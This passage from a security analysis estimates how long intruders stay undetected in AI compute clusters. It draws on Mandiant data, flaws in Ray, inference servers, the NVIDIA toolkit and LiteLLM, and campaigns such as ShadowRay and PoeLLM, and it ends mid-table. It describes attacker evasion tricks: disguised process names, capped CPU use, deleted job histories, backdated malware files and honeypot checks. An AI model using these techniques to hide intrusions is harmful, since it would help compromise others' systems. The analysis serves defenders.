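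AI clusters probably have worse sensors than Mandiant's clients because of the reduced logging and hard-to-inspect containers described earlier, which would make two weeks too low an estimate. Monitoring at the edge of the cluster may also have gaps. In one of Mandiant's investigations, all traffic to the cloud from a compromised part of the network appeared to come from a single address, so the investigators could not work out which of it came from the compromised machines. The owner of a cluster whose workers share one outgoing address would have the same difficulty unless another log recorded each worker's connections.

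Clusters are easier to monitor than network appliances. A Linux worker node can run a sensor if its owner accepts the slowdown, while the maker of an appliance may not permit one. Clusters also have sources of evidence that an office network lacks, such as job records and GPU measurements. An operator who reads these might notice a cryptominer sooner than Mandiant's median dwell time suggests, even without a runtime sensor.

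How quickly intruders are caught depends on the staff's attention as well as the equipment. Mandiant describes a company where an employee downloaded a copy of a remote-login program with malware hidden in it. The gang that had planted the malware passed its access to a second gang, which stole a large amount of customer data and then deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, someone there downloaded another program with hidden malware, and a third gang got in. This time the security team removed the intruders within two hours of their first access.

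Mandiant credits the team's heightened vigilance, but outside investigators were also on site and the company may have added tools in the meantime, either of which could have helped. Still, the episode suggests that clusters with identical sensors can have very different dwell times, depending on whether anyone is watching for intruders.

Mandiant's statistics cover targeted attacks, and cryptocurrency mining is usually opportunistic. The full report's list of ways intruders made money other than by extortion includes payment fraud and stolen gift cards, but not mining. Its timeline of campaigns does include one group that used the mining program XMRig together with TruffleHog, a tool that searches for passwords and keys. This suggests that miners are present in the sample but rare, so we can't infer much from the 14-day median about how long they go undetected.

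Two weeks could be too short or too long for miners, depending more on the victim than on the intruder. A miner who takes every GPU in a busy cluster will delay researchers' jobs, and the researchers are likely to complain within days. A miner who uses idle GPUs at an institution where nobody checks utilisation could go undetected for months.

Accounting for spies raises the estimate a lot. If every intruder in AI clusters were a spy, and clusters were as well monitored as the networks in Mandiant's espionage cases, the median time undetected would be 122 days, or about four months. Spies are presumably only some of the intruders, but their share may well be larger than the 16% of groups in Mandiant's sample, because model weights and unpublished research are the sort of thing states want. For a laboratory mainly worried about espionage, 122 days is a better starting point than 14.

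The methods of entry also differ. In Mandiant's cloud cases, intruders mostly got in by deceiving people or using credentials. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into granting access, accounted for 23%, and software flaws for only 6%. The attackers in the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign needed neither deception nor credentials, because the clusters accepted jobs from strangers. The effect on dwell time is unclear. An employee who has second thoughts about a phone call may report it the same day, whereas no employee is involved when a program submits a job, which would make two weeks too low an estimate. But researchers who scan the internet can find an open interface and warn its owner, which might end the intrusion early.

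The weakest assumption is that discovered cases are typical of all cases, since nobody can check it against intrusions that remain undiscovered. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, told The Stack he expected that many organisations that looked for the BRICKSTORM group would find it had been in their networks for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* adds that companies may keep finding traces for at least two years.

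Mandiant's two-week median would double if there were roughly one undiscovered intrusion, lasting longer than a month, for every four known ones. Its percentages imply that intruders were discovered within 30 days in about 254 of the 412 investigations. Adding 96 longer, undiscovered intrusions would bring the total to 508 and the median to about 30 days, since 254 is half of 508. Raising the median to six months would take about 316 undiscovered intrusions, or roughly three for every four known ones.

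Missing cases can also be short, as when a rival gang soon deletes an intruder's miner. Such cases pull the median down, and even fewer of them are needed to shift it substantially. About 171 of the 412 known intruders were discovered within a week. Adding 70 unrecorded intrusions of a week or less, about one for every six known cases, would bring the short cases to 241 of 482 and halve the median to seven days.

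Defenders could help find out which kind is more common in AI clusters. Mandiant recommends routine threat hunting, in which analysts search a network for intruders without waiting for an alert. If the owners of a few hundred randomly chosen clusters all did this in the same month and published the results, their findings would give a first idea of how many intruders the alerts had missed.

The dwell times from such a search would need correcting, because an intruder who stays for 400 days is 40 times as likely to be present on any given day as one who stays for 10. Without the correction, the hunters would report mostly long intrusions, even if most intruders left within two weeks. The search would also miss intruders skilled enough to hide, so even the corrected count of long intrusions would be a minimum.

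## Flaws in the software that runs distributed AI jobs

Intruders rarely got in through software flaws in Mandiant's cloud cases, but such flaws may matter more in AI clusters, because schedulers and inference servers run code or act on messages from a network. If these programs don't check who sent them the code or messages, an outsider can use them as their owners do.

The developers of these programs generally assumed that everyone on the network could be trusted. Ray's documentation warns that any client can run arbitrary code, and that the dashboard, the job-submission interface and the remote client each give complete access to the cluster and its underlying machines. Anyone who reaches one of these three can submit a job, or send a Python object that runs code when Ray unpacks it.

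This design is reasonable on a closed network because the chemist's colleagues are already allowed to run programs there. It fails when someone connects the cluster to the internet, and it can fail even on a closed network if a colleague's browser or a container image brings in a stranger's code.

### The dispute over Ray's job interface

The best-known flaw in Ray is CVE-2023-48022, which was listed in the public vulnerability catalogue on 28 November 2023. Bishop Fox, a security company, classed it as a lack of authentication for a critical function. With Ray's default settings, anyone who could reach the interface could submit jobs, delete them and read sensitive information. On a typical Amazon installation, they could also try to obtain the machines' cloud credentials. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, according to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022*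 (2023), but NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) labels it "Disputed".

Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputes the listing. *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), which Anyscale published two days later, argued that Ray is meant to run code remotely. In the company's view, anyone who can send requests to the dashboard is already inside the security boundary, so a bug that lets them run code gives them no new power. Isolation therefore has to come from the network around the cluster. Anyscale called the lack of authentication "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". It also feared that users would rely on built-in authentication and neglect the network. It still promised to add authentication as an extra layer of defence, and did so almost two years later.

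The maintainers are right that outsiders can't use the flaw only where operators close off the network, and many don't. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at over 200,000, up from a few thousand in early 2024. Some of these are honeypots, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Their employer, Oligo Security, also sells protection for such systems. The count is therefore weak evidence about break-ins, but it suggests that a warning in the documentation hasn't stopped many operators from exposing Ray to the internet.

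In 2024 the two companies also disagreed about the consequences of the flaw. Oligo's researchers said that attackers had used it to compromise thousands of Ray servers, while Anyscale told TechTarget that it had received no reports of exploitation. Both statements could be true, because some victims may not have noticed the intrusion and others may not have thought to tell Anyscale.

### A developer's browser as a bridge

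CVE-2025-62593 is a stronger argument against the maintainers' position than the number of exposed servers, because it endangered people who had followed the maintainers' advice. An attacker could target a developer who ran Ray on a laptop or an internal server that nobody outside could reach, and the developer only had to open a malicious web page or a page with a malicious advertisement.

The attack relies on DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name points the browser first to the attacker's server and then to an address inside the developer's network. The browser then treats Ray as part of the attacker's website and lets the page send it requests. Ray tried to prevent this by recognising browsers from the label they attach to each request. According to the CVE Program's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), this guard was insufficient because a page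 can change that label. Ray's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Ray is vulnerable to Critical RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to authenticate job submission.

The CVE Program published the flaw on 26 November 2025 with a severity score of 9.4, and Ray 2.52.0 fixed it. But in versions up to 2.53.0, the guard did not cover deletion requests, so a web page could still delete jobs or shut down services (OSV, 2026). Version 2.54.0 closed that gap.

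On 17 August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2025-62593, a flaw in Ray, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it. Attackers had probably started exploiting it long before it was listed. *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (Field Effect, 2026) cites researchers who saw a botnet's operators start using the flaw within days of its disclosure.

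The listing came 264 days after publication. An operator who kept logs for 90 days and began looking for intruders only after the listing could search back only to 19 May, and would no longer have records of any break-in during the previous winter.

### Whether Ray now checks who is asking

Ray has offered authentication since version 2.52.0. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a single secret token that every part of the cluster and every client must present. Ray drops and logs requests without a valid token, so operators who turn the feature on also get a record of failed attempts.

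Saglam wrote that Ray's token authentication would be on by default, but version 2.52.0 shipped with it off. VulnCheck recorded this default as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, with a severity of 9.3. In May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* documentation still listed "disabled" as the default.

The default has since changed in two steps. According to the Ray documentation of November 2026, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for local clusters, which run on a developer's own machine. In that version, if someone starts a head node by hand without a token, it logs a warning but still runs unprotected. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, so a head node without a token will not start unless its operator has deliberately disabled authentication.

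Version 2.56.1 came out in July 2026, according to NewReleases' *ray-project/ray ray-2.56.1*. Any cluster installed before then accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it until someone upgrades it or changes the setting.

All users share the same Ray token, so a valid token doesn't identify the sender. The token never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted by default. An intruder who copies it can submit jobs that pass the check and so don't appear in the log of refused requests. On Kubernetes, operators can instead have Ray check each user's own permissions, which should make it easier to trace a job to an account.

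### What a malicious Ray job leaves behind

Ray's job history and the output each job printed are the natural places to look for signs of intrusion. Lumelsky and Elbaz found intruders' reverse shells in the histories of compromised clusters, along with error messages from attempts that had failed for lack of permission. The intruders could also read these messages and used them to correct their programs.

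Ray's job history may be incomplete because outsiders who can submit jobs can also delete them, but a copy of the history on another machine would survive the deletion. Without authentication, Ray can't reliably identify who submitted a job, so investigators need the network's connection records to find the address it came from. If the attacker used a developer's browser, that address is the developer's own. In that case, the log of name lookups is better evidence, because it shows the name of an outside website suddenly pointing to an internal address.

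An intruder's job can easily pass for an ordinary one. Like the chemist's training job, a mining job downloads software, reads credentials for a cloud account, starts further processes and runs on every GPU it can get, perhaps for days.

An intruder's job differs from a legitimate one in its content. A cryptocurrency miner fetches its program from a source that nobody at the university uses, and it produces no model. An intruder may also search for passwords that a training job would never need. An administrator who reads the command and the output has a fair chance of detecting these differences, but a rule that compares only job names and requested GPUs probably doesn't. If the job record contains no trustworthy user name, the administrator also has to ask every user whether the job is theirs.

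### Messages between inference servers

An inference server may split a large model across several processes or machines, which then constantly exchange messages. Many servers written in Python send these messages through a library called ZeroMQ. Some of them used pickle, Python's built-in format, to convert objects in memory into messages and back. Pickle can run instructions contained in a message while decoding it, so if a server decodes messages from any sender, an attacker can run code on it by sending a message.

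Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and later in several inference servers, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used inference server, begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, another such server. Modular borrowed from both for its Max Server. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November 2025.

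Oligo disclosed vLLM's version of the flaw, CVE-2025-30165, in May 2025. The project responded by switching its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA fixed its server, TensorRT-LLM, the same month by requiring each message to carry a code that only holders of a shared secret can compute. Modular switched to a safer format in June. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had no fix.

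Oligo demonstrated break-ins on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no real victims. It found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. The number of vulnerable inference servers is presumably smaller, because many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ and not all of them use pickle.

An attack of this kind bypasses both the scheduler and the customer gateway, so it creates no job record and no entry in the log of customer requests. The only traces are a connection record, if the cluster keeps them for internal ports, and anything a runtime sensor on the host recorded. According to Oligo, the sign of an attack is a decoded message followed immediately by code execution or a new process. The company sells a sensor that looks for this sequence, but gives no figures for how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

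A command shell that appears hours after an inference server loads its model is much harder to explain than the decoding or a new worker process. A busy server decodes data all the time, and inference servers start worker processes when they load a model. But watching for new processes only helps against intruders who start one. Code that stays inside the server's own process has the server's access to the model's weights and customers' requests, and it would look the same as the server in a list of running programs.

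### Containers that take over their host

A container can use a GPU only if software on the host connects it to the driver. On NVIDIA machines, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes this connection. Each time a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host with full administrator rights.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how the helper accepted settings from the container image, the package of files from which the container starts. A malicious image could use these settings to make the helper load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the whole host. Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and has a severity score of 9.0.

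Wiz points out that the machine doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. The attacker needs somebody to start the image, and in a cloud service where customers run their own containers, the attacker can be a customer. Control of the host would expose the data and models of everyone else on that machine. The day after Wiz's article appeared, CISA assessed that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw (CVE Program, 2025).

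The best trace is the image, because it has to contain both the unusual setting and the code to be loaded. The scheduler or Kubernetes records which image each job used, and the image registry, where machines fetch images, may still have a copy. If the attacker has deleted that copy, the job record provides only the image's name. On the host, a sufficiently detailed runtime sensor could record the helper loading a file from inside the container, which its normal work does not require.

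Everything else about the job can look normal, and the container could go on to train an ordinary model. The helper runs whenever a GPU container starts, so its appearance in a process list is not evidence of an intrusion. It also does its work outside the container and before the user's program begins, so someone who examined only that program's behaviour inside the container would miss the intrusion.

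### Commands through a model gateway

LiteLLM, a gateway program that forwards requests, can also connect models to outside tools. An administrator can test a connection before saving it. Some tools run as programs on the gateway's own machine, so the test request may include a command to start one.

According to the CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026), the test functions ran this command for anyone with a valid key to the gateway, without checking whether the key belonged to an administrator. An employee with a low-privilege key, or a thief who had stolen one, could therefore run commands on the gateway's machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affects versions from 1.74.2 up to 1.83.7, which fixed it by restricting the test functions to administrators.

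The CVE Program published the flaw on 8 May 2026, and CISA added it to the list of exploited flaws a month later. Shortly before CISA did so, the security company Horizon3.ai had shown that attackers might not need a key. It got past the key check by combining the flaw with another in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses (The Hacker News, 2026).

When CISA listed the flaw, nobody had published who the attackers were, how many systems they had targeted or whether any attack had succeeded, so no dwell times are available. In November 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE still showed attempts against honeypots run by the Shadowserver Foundation. The daily count averaged 29 over the previous 30 days and 65 over the previous 90, which suggests that interest is declining.

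This kind of intrusion should leave two records, which are most useful together. The web log of the gateway, or of a proxy in front of it, shows a request to one of the test functions, and the host's process record shows the gateway starting a program at the same moment. The Hacker News recommends checking for programs started this way. It also recommends checking for requests with an odd value in the Host header, the field that names the intended website, because this may indicate the Starlette flaw. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, suggests searching the application, proxy and web-firewall logs for the test functions, but describes its suggestions as starting points, not tested rules.

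An administrator who tests a new tool leaves the same two records, because the test also starts a program. A request is suspicious if it was made with an ordinary employee's key or if its command is unrelated to any tool the company uses. If the attacker used an administrator's stolen key, only the command reveals the intrusion.

### Why scanners for outdated software miss these flaws

Many companies look for vulnerabilities with scanners that compare the version number of each installed program with a database of known flaws. This works when a flaw affects certain versions, a later version fixes it, and the database records both facts correctly. CVE-2023-48022 meets none of these conditions well.

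NVD lists only two versions of Ray as affected. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) lists every version up to 2.49.2 as affected and gives no fixed version. The table shows what a scanner would find using each list.

| Ray version | Built-in authentication | On NVD's list | On OSV's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8.0 | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2.40.0 | None | No | Yes |
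| 2.54.0 | Available, off by default | No | No |

Neither list covers clusters on version 2.54.0 with default settings, which accept jobs without authentication. VulnCheck has a separate entry for the insecure default, but it is for version 2.52.0. The scanner can't use the version number to determine whether a cluster is open, because two clusters on 2.54.0 may differ in the one setting that controls whether authentication is required.

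The dispute made the flaw harder to detect. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that many scanners ignore disputed entries, and that researchers had found the flaw missing from several databases, including OSV. GitHub, whose entry OSV now reproduces, did not review the flaw until September 2025, 22 months after publication. Red Hat's tracking entry, *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), dates from August 2025. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ray package* lists a later report of the flaw, covering versions 2.9.3 to 2.40.0, as withdrawn because it was a duplicate.

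Even a scanner that flags the flaw is of little help. Lumelsky and Elbaz note that there is no specific version to upgrade to, so the warning would come back after every update, and a busy team might reasonably decide to silence it.

Flaws that spread through copied code are hard to find because a scanner that detects the flaw in vLLM will miss the same lines in SGLang unless someone has registered the flaw for SGLang too. Oligo calls known but unregistered flaws "shadow vulnerabilities" and includes those remaining in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve. Severity scores can also mislead. Meta's flaw has one score of 6.3 and another of 9.3, so a team that repairs only critical flaws might skip it, depending on which score its scanner uses.

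The scanner may not detect that the software is installed. Field Effect says that AI teams often install Ray as a Python package, which ordinary software inventories may miss, and that many copies run in containers outside normal management. Other products can also include LiteLLM. The CVE record for its flaw lists components of Red Hat's OpenShift AI as affected, so a company could be running the vulnerable code without having chosen LiteLLM.

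Version checks work better for the NVIDIA toolkit, which has a clear fix in version 1.17.8, provided the scanner examines the host and not just the containers. They can still raise false alarms, because NVIDIA lets operators switch off the faulty part of the helper instead of upgrading. A scanner that reads only the version number will keep flagging those machines even though they are no longer vulnerable.

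For Ray, a more reliable check is to test from outside whether the running cluster accepts a job without credentials. This would find an open interface regardless of the version number or how the maintainers classify the flaw. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend an open-source tool for verifying a cluster's configuration.

Scans of this kind don't find an intruder who is already inside. Upgrading doesn't remove one either, and it may destroy evidence. Field Effect advises operators to rebuild and redeploy their container images, which removes the vulnerable version but also any logs stored only in the old containers. To find out whether someone got in before the upgrade, an operator has to copy the job history and logs first.

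## Recorded intrusions into AI clusters and how long they lasted

Researchers consider ShadowRay the first known campaign against AI clusters. The main evidence was the job history in Ray. Anyone who can open a Ray dashboard can read the list of past jobs, including an intruder's, so an outsider can investigate a break-in without the owner's help. Researchers at Oligo Security read many exposed dashboards in early 2024 and gave the campaign its name. They announced it on 26 March 2024, according to *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, a commentary by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

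### The first ShadowRay campaign

On 5 September 2023, an intruder's job opened a reverse shell on a Ray cluster, the oldest such shell that Oligo found. Intruders installed a cryptocurrency miner on 21 February 2024, but public scan data showed that an internet address connected with the miner had also been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023.

The shell is good evidence that somebody was inside a cluster that day, 84 days before the public vulnerability catalogue listed the flaw. The open port is weaker evidence, and Oligo's article doesn't make clear whose address it was on. An open port at a victim's address would show only that outsiders could have connected since September, while one at the attackers' address would show when they had a server ready.

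Oligo wrote that intruders had held some machines for "at least 7 months". The period from 5 September to the announcement is 203 days, a little under seven months. Counting all of it as one stay assumes that the September intruder was still in the same cluster in March. A job record shows when a shell opened, but the shell may have closed an hour later. The February miner started at most 34 days before the announcement. Estimates of how long intruders stayed in this campaign can therefore range from about one month to nearly seven, depending on the trace used.

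MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack campaigns, lists *ShadowRay* as first seen in September 2023 and last seen in March 2024. Both dates come from Oligo and describe the campaign rather than any single intrusion. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) says that independent researchers confirmed the exploitation. It also lists an Ars Technica headline, dated the day after the announcement, about thousands of hacked servers. These accounts probably all draw on the same investigation.

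Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters, which is consistent with the headlines about thousands of servers because a cluster contains many machines. Most of the clusters it identified already had miners or reverse shells on them when it contacted the owners. Owners who hadn't noticed the intrusion learned of it through this external notification. Their dwell time ended on the day they read Oligo's message, but Oligo has not published those dates.

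Ordinary antivirus software would have missed at least some of the intruders' tools. One of their scripts tried to obtain administrator rights. When Oligo submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, none of the 59 products flagged it.

### ShadowRay 2.0 and the 22-hour shell

Oligo's researchers looked at Ray again in 2025 because some of their customers were running it. In early November they found a second campaign on exposed clusters, by different attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who published the findings on 18 November 2025, write that it "could have been active since September 2024". If so, it had been running for about 14 months when they found it, but they don't give the evidence for the earlier date.

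The campaign continued after it was discovered. The attackers kept their programs on GitLab, a site where developers share code, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November. They reappeared on GitHub, a similar site, on 10 November. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours. Infected machines checked for new versions of the programs every 15 minutes, so each removal interrupted the updates. Removing an account would not by itself have removed the attackers from a cluster, because they had also added their own SSH keys to some machines.

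Because the attackers spread through Ray's own scheduling, a monitor that looks for break-ins between machines would have found none.

The program also asked Ray how many processors the cluster had, and requested 60% of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe this as limiting CPU use to about 60%, but in a cluster of more than a thousand machines, they observed CPUs running at 100% on 60% of the cluster. A chart of individual machines would have shown hundreds of them at full load, but an operator who watched only the average for the whole cluster would have seen a moderate load.

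The attackers gave their programs the names of ordinary system tasks. Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use on a machine where a program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. A process can hold memory without computing anything, so this mismatch doesn't prove mining, but an administrator who noticed it would have had a reason to investigate. In the SANSAR intrusion, attackers modified NVML, NVIDIA's library for monitoring and managing GPUs.

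Lumelsky and Elbaz watched some of the malicious jobs as they ran, and saw one reverse shell that had been open for 22 hours. This is the only figure in their report for how long an intruder had access to a particular cluster. The 22 hours is a minimum, because the intruder got in before opening the shell and may have stayed long after the researchers looked.

The 200,000 exposed Ray servers were not necessarily compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say what share they confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, so nobody can derive an infection rate from the count. They also give different totals, more than 230,000 in the introduction and more than 200,000 later in the report. In a chart caption, they describe the growth since 2024 as tenfold, although growth from a few thousand would be much larger.

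### What the ComfyUI attackers left in the open

The first evidence of the campaign against ComfyUI servers came from the attackers' machine. On 12 March 2026, Censys, which scans the internet and sells access to the results, noticed a suspicious server with a publicly readable directory. Over the next few days, the directory grew from a handful of files to more than a hundred, including the attackers' scanning tools, malware and a log of their break-ins.

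The log covers one round of scanning. The attackers' program had tried about 6,400 of the 105,210 addresses on its list and found 624 ComfyUI servers. It judged 214 of them vulnerable and recorded 97 successful break-ins. Censys checked hosts that the program had listed as vulnerable and found that many were open but some required a login. Either the program had been wrong about those, or their owners had added a login since. The attackers had run into many honeypots, so some of the 97 break-ins may have been into decoys.

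The attackers' account with a mining service showed no income on 11 March and was earning by 28 March. In an update dated 8 April, Censys described a newer version of the malware. The campaign therefore lasted at least four weeks, and Censys found it almost at the beginning. The intruders presumably broke into most of their victims' systems after researchers knew of the operation. Early discovery of a campaign helps a victim only if the warning reaches the system's owner. Censys doesn't report dwell time for any of the victims.

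Even the owners would have trouble reconstructing some of those dwell times. After a break-in, the attackers' program deleted ComfyUI's record of past work, the nearest equivalent of Ray's job history. The malware also put old dates on the copies of itself that it left across the disk, so an investigator who sorted files by date would not find them among the recent ones. The attackers' control panel would not show how long a machine had been compromised either, because the database layout Censys published has a field for when each machine last reported but not for when it first did.

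Reinfection makes dwell time harder to measure. The attackers planted a component that downloaded the malware again every six hours, and they rescanned for open servers every three to four hours. An owner who deleted the miner at noon could have had it back by the evening. The dwell time ended when she discovered the first miner, and the hours after that count as containment. If she thought the miner was gone and found it again two months later, a record with only one discovery date would omit either the quick first discovery or the two months that followed.

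### PoeLLM, as seen from the network

Lumen, a US network operator, detected a campaign by watching traffic. In early June 2026, its research team, Black Lotus Labs, was investigating a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway device for company networks. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Help Net Security) reports that one hijacked device contacted an unfamiliar server and soon began scanning for other vulnerable machines. The researchers traced the connection to malware they named PoeLLM. *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) reported their findings on 7 October.

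Each infected machine finds its command-and-control server by reading a poem on GitHub. The malware takes four words from fixed places in the poem and converts them to the four numbers of an internet address. The attacker changes the words to move to a new server. GitHub keeps the date of every change, so the researchers could trace the poem back to its first version on 13 April 2026. The attacker had changed it 11 times by October, most recently in September, according to TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'*.

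13 April marks the attacker's preparations, not the first access to any known victim. Early traffic suggested a short period of testing, and wide scanning began in May. Lumen noticed the hijacked device about seven weeks after the first version of the poem, and the public heard of the campaign four months later. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (Tom's Hardware) notes that three of the 12 control servers were still active and the malware was infecting new machines when Lumen published. The campaign was therefore still running at the end of the 177 days from April to October.

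Lumen counted more than 3,400 victims. Most appeared to run LiteLLM, the model gateway, or Ollama, a program that runs language models on the owner's hardware. Hundreds ran software unrelated to AI, such as Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF. Even LiteLLM or Ollama may run on a single server that isn't part of a cluster. PoeLLM is therefore better evidence about exposed AI services than about large training clusters.

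The malware contains code that targets CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in LiteLLM's test functions, so PoeLLM's operator could plausibly have carried out some of the attacks on that flaw that were still unattributed in June. A fix had been available since April, before the wide scanning began, so owners who updated promptly would have been protected against these attacks.

Lumen's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how long the infections lasted. Ankura (2026), a consultancy's news bulletin, reports a peak of about 800 active machines per day, and Clubic's *Pour piloter son malware, ce pirate a caché les adresses* reports peaks above 800. If the daily count never exceeded about 800, the 3,400 victims were active for at most 800 × 177 = 141,600 machine-days between 13 April and 7 October, or an average of at most about 42 days each.

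This average is an upper limit on the activity that Lumen could see, and dwell time may have been longer or shorter. An infected machine that was silent for a week would not have counted as active that week. A cloud server that changed its address might have counted as two victims, which would make the true average higher. The calculation also includes machines that had only just been infected when the report was published. And a machine may have stopped being active without anyone discovering the miner. Still, most victims can't have been visibly active for the whole campaign.

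An intruder who controls a server can hide a process from its owner, but the server's traffic still has to cross other equipment, where a network operator such as Lumen can see it. Lumen said it had blocked traffic to and from the control servers. That should cut them off from victims whose traffic passes through Lumen's network, but it doesn't tell the victims that anyone broke in.

### A crash and a decoy

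The fastest public discovery came from a mistake in the malware. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM on the site where Python programmers download packages. The versions stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and could spread through Kubernetes clusters. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, the attack came to light because the package crashed inside a code editor. Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch investigated.

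FutureSearch puts the time from the first symptom to public disclosure at 72 minutes. That is roughly the dwell time on McMahon's machine plus the time he took to investigate and write a warning, so little can be inferred from it about dwell times on other machines. Lumen's researchers cite an estimate of roughly 2,500 victims. Each still had to hear the warning, check whether they had installed one of the two versions, and look for backdoors. A thief with a better-tested program might have gone unnoticed for much longer, because the accounts of the discovery don't suggest that any monitoring system had raised an alarm.

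Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a cryptocurrency miner that targets Ollama servers. Akamai, which sells network and security services, caught the miner on its own honeypot. The miner limited itself to 50% of the CPU and used a name that resembled a system task's. The honeypot showed how the malware works but, like any decoy, could not show how long it would go undetected on a real server.

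Honeypots may also become less useful. The updated ComfyUI malware first looks for signs that it is running on a researcher's test machine and exits if it finds enough. If other attackers do the same, honeypots will catch the careless ones, whom real victims probably also notice soonest.

### From campaigns to single victims

A campaign's length sets an upper limit on how long the intruders stayed in any one cluster, provided that its starting date is right. The actual stay may be much shorter. Suppose one gang breaks into a new cluster every day for 200 days, and each owner removes it the next day. Another gang enters 200 clusters on the first day and stays in all of them until researchers expose it on day 200. A catalogue would list both as 200-day campaigns, although the dwell time is one day in the first case and 200 in the second. For ShadowRay 2.0 the upper limit is 14 months, which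 is too high to be of much use.

Better figures probably exist for Ray. The job history shows when the first malicious job ran, unless the intruder deleted it, and Oligo knows when it told each owner. For owners who had not already noticed the intrusion, the time between the two would be the dwell time, or a minimum if the intruder got in earlier by another route. Publishing a few hundred of these figures, without names, would improve the record more than another count of exposed servers.

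Even those figures would need the correction for long stays described earlier in the discussion of threat hunting. They would also cover only clusters with open dashboards, and organisations that leave a dashboard open to the internet may be worse at noticing intruders than others.

Investigations inside victims' systems could fill part of the gap. Microsoft (2026) describes activity against three AI systems: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow deployment (which retrieves documents for language models) and a Kestra deployment (which runs automated workflows). Investigators with this kind of access can compare internal logs, bills and the owner's account of how the intrusion was discovered, none of which are available to an outside scanner.

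### Why miners dominate the record

Outsiders discovered all four large campaigns: ShadowRay, ShadowRay 2.0, the ComfyUI attacks and PoeLLM. Among Mandiant's clients, victims discovered about half of the intrusions themselves. The four campaigns are poor evidence of how often owners of AI clusters notice intruders, because a research team that finds hundreds of victims has more reason to publish a report than an administrator who finds one miner.

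Mining also leaves evidence that outsiders can see. A miner has to connect to a mining service, and these services often publish rankings of their users. Oligo found one of the first ShadowRay attackers ranked 148th of 3,216 miners on one service. The main thing the first 900 PoeLLM victims had in common was contact with a mining service. If an intruder had only copied the keys from those servers and left, there would have been no such contact, and researchers searching for it would have missed the servers.

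These reports mostly describe theft where a miner had already attracted attention or where the thief used a public job interface. In the first campaign, Oligo found jobs that had read the file of encrypted passwords on victims' machines. It also found keys for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe on compromised clusters, but that doesn't show that anyone copied them. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the later attackers did take database passwords. They also found a server with access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, but they write only that attackers could have stolen such material. The company would need records of what left its network to find out whether anyone did.

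Mining campaigns have operated on exposed AI systems for months, and in at least one cluster an intruder had a working shell for nearly a day. No public case of espionage in an AI training cluster has reliable dates for both entry and discovery. Such intrusions may be rare, the people who find them may keep quiet, or nobody may have found them yet. We can't tell which from the published cases.

Most of the companies that reported these cases sell related products. Oligo's report on ShadowRay 2.0 ends with pictures of its own sensor detecting the attack, and Lumen and Akamai sell network protection. Each company found the kind of intrusion that its own equipment can detect, so the record reflects their products as well as the attackers' habits.

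Security vendors' commercial interest matters most when they can choose which numbers to report. A vendor can headline a large count of exposed servers without stating how many were compromised, and "at least 7 months" sounds worse than 203 days between two traces that may come from different intruders. Other details are easier to trust because outsiders can check them. Oligo and Censys published the addresses and file fingerprints they found, and GitLab and GitHub took down the attackers' accounts after Oligo reported them.

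### The dated cases side by side

The table includes cases from commercial platforms as well as the campaigns. Only the rows for GFN.am, Fireworks AI, Chainstack and Rackspace give a dwell time. Their median is about three days, but that figure can't be applied to AI clusters, because four cases are too few and one of these companies runs blockchain systems and another streams games. Three of the four intrusions also began in October or November 2026, so censoring is a problem here too.

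| Case | First known activity | Discovery | What revealed it | What the dates measure |
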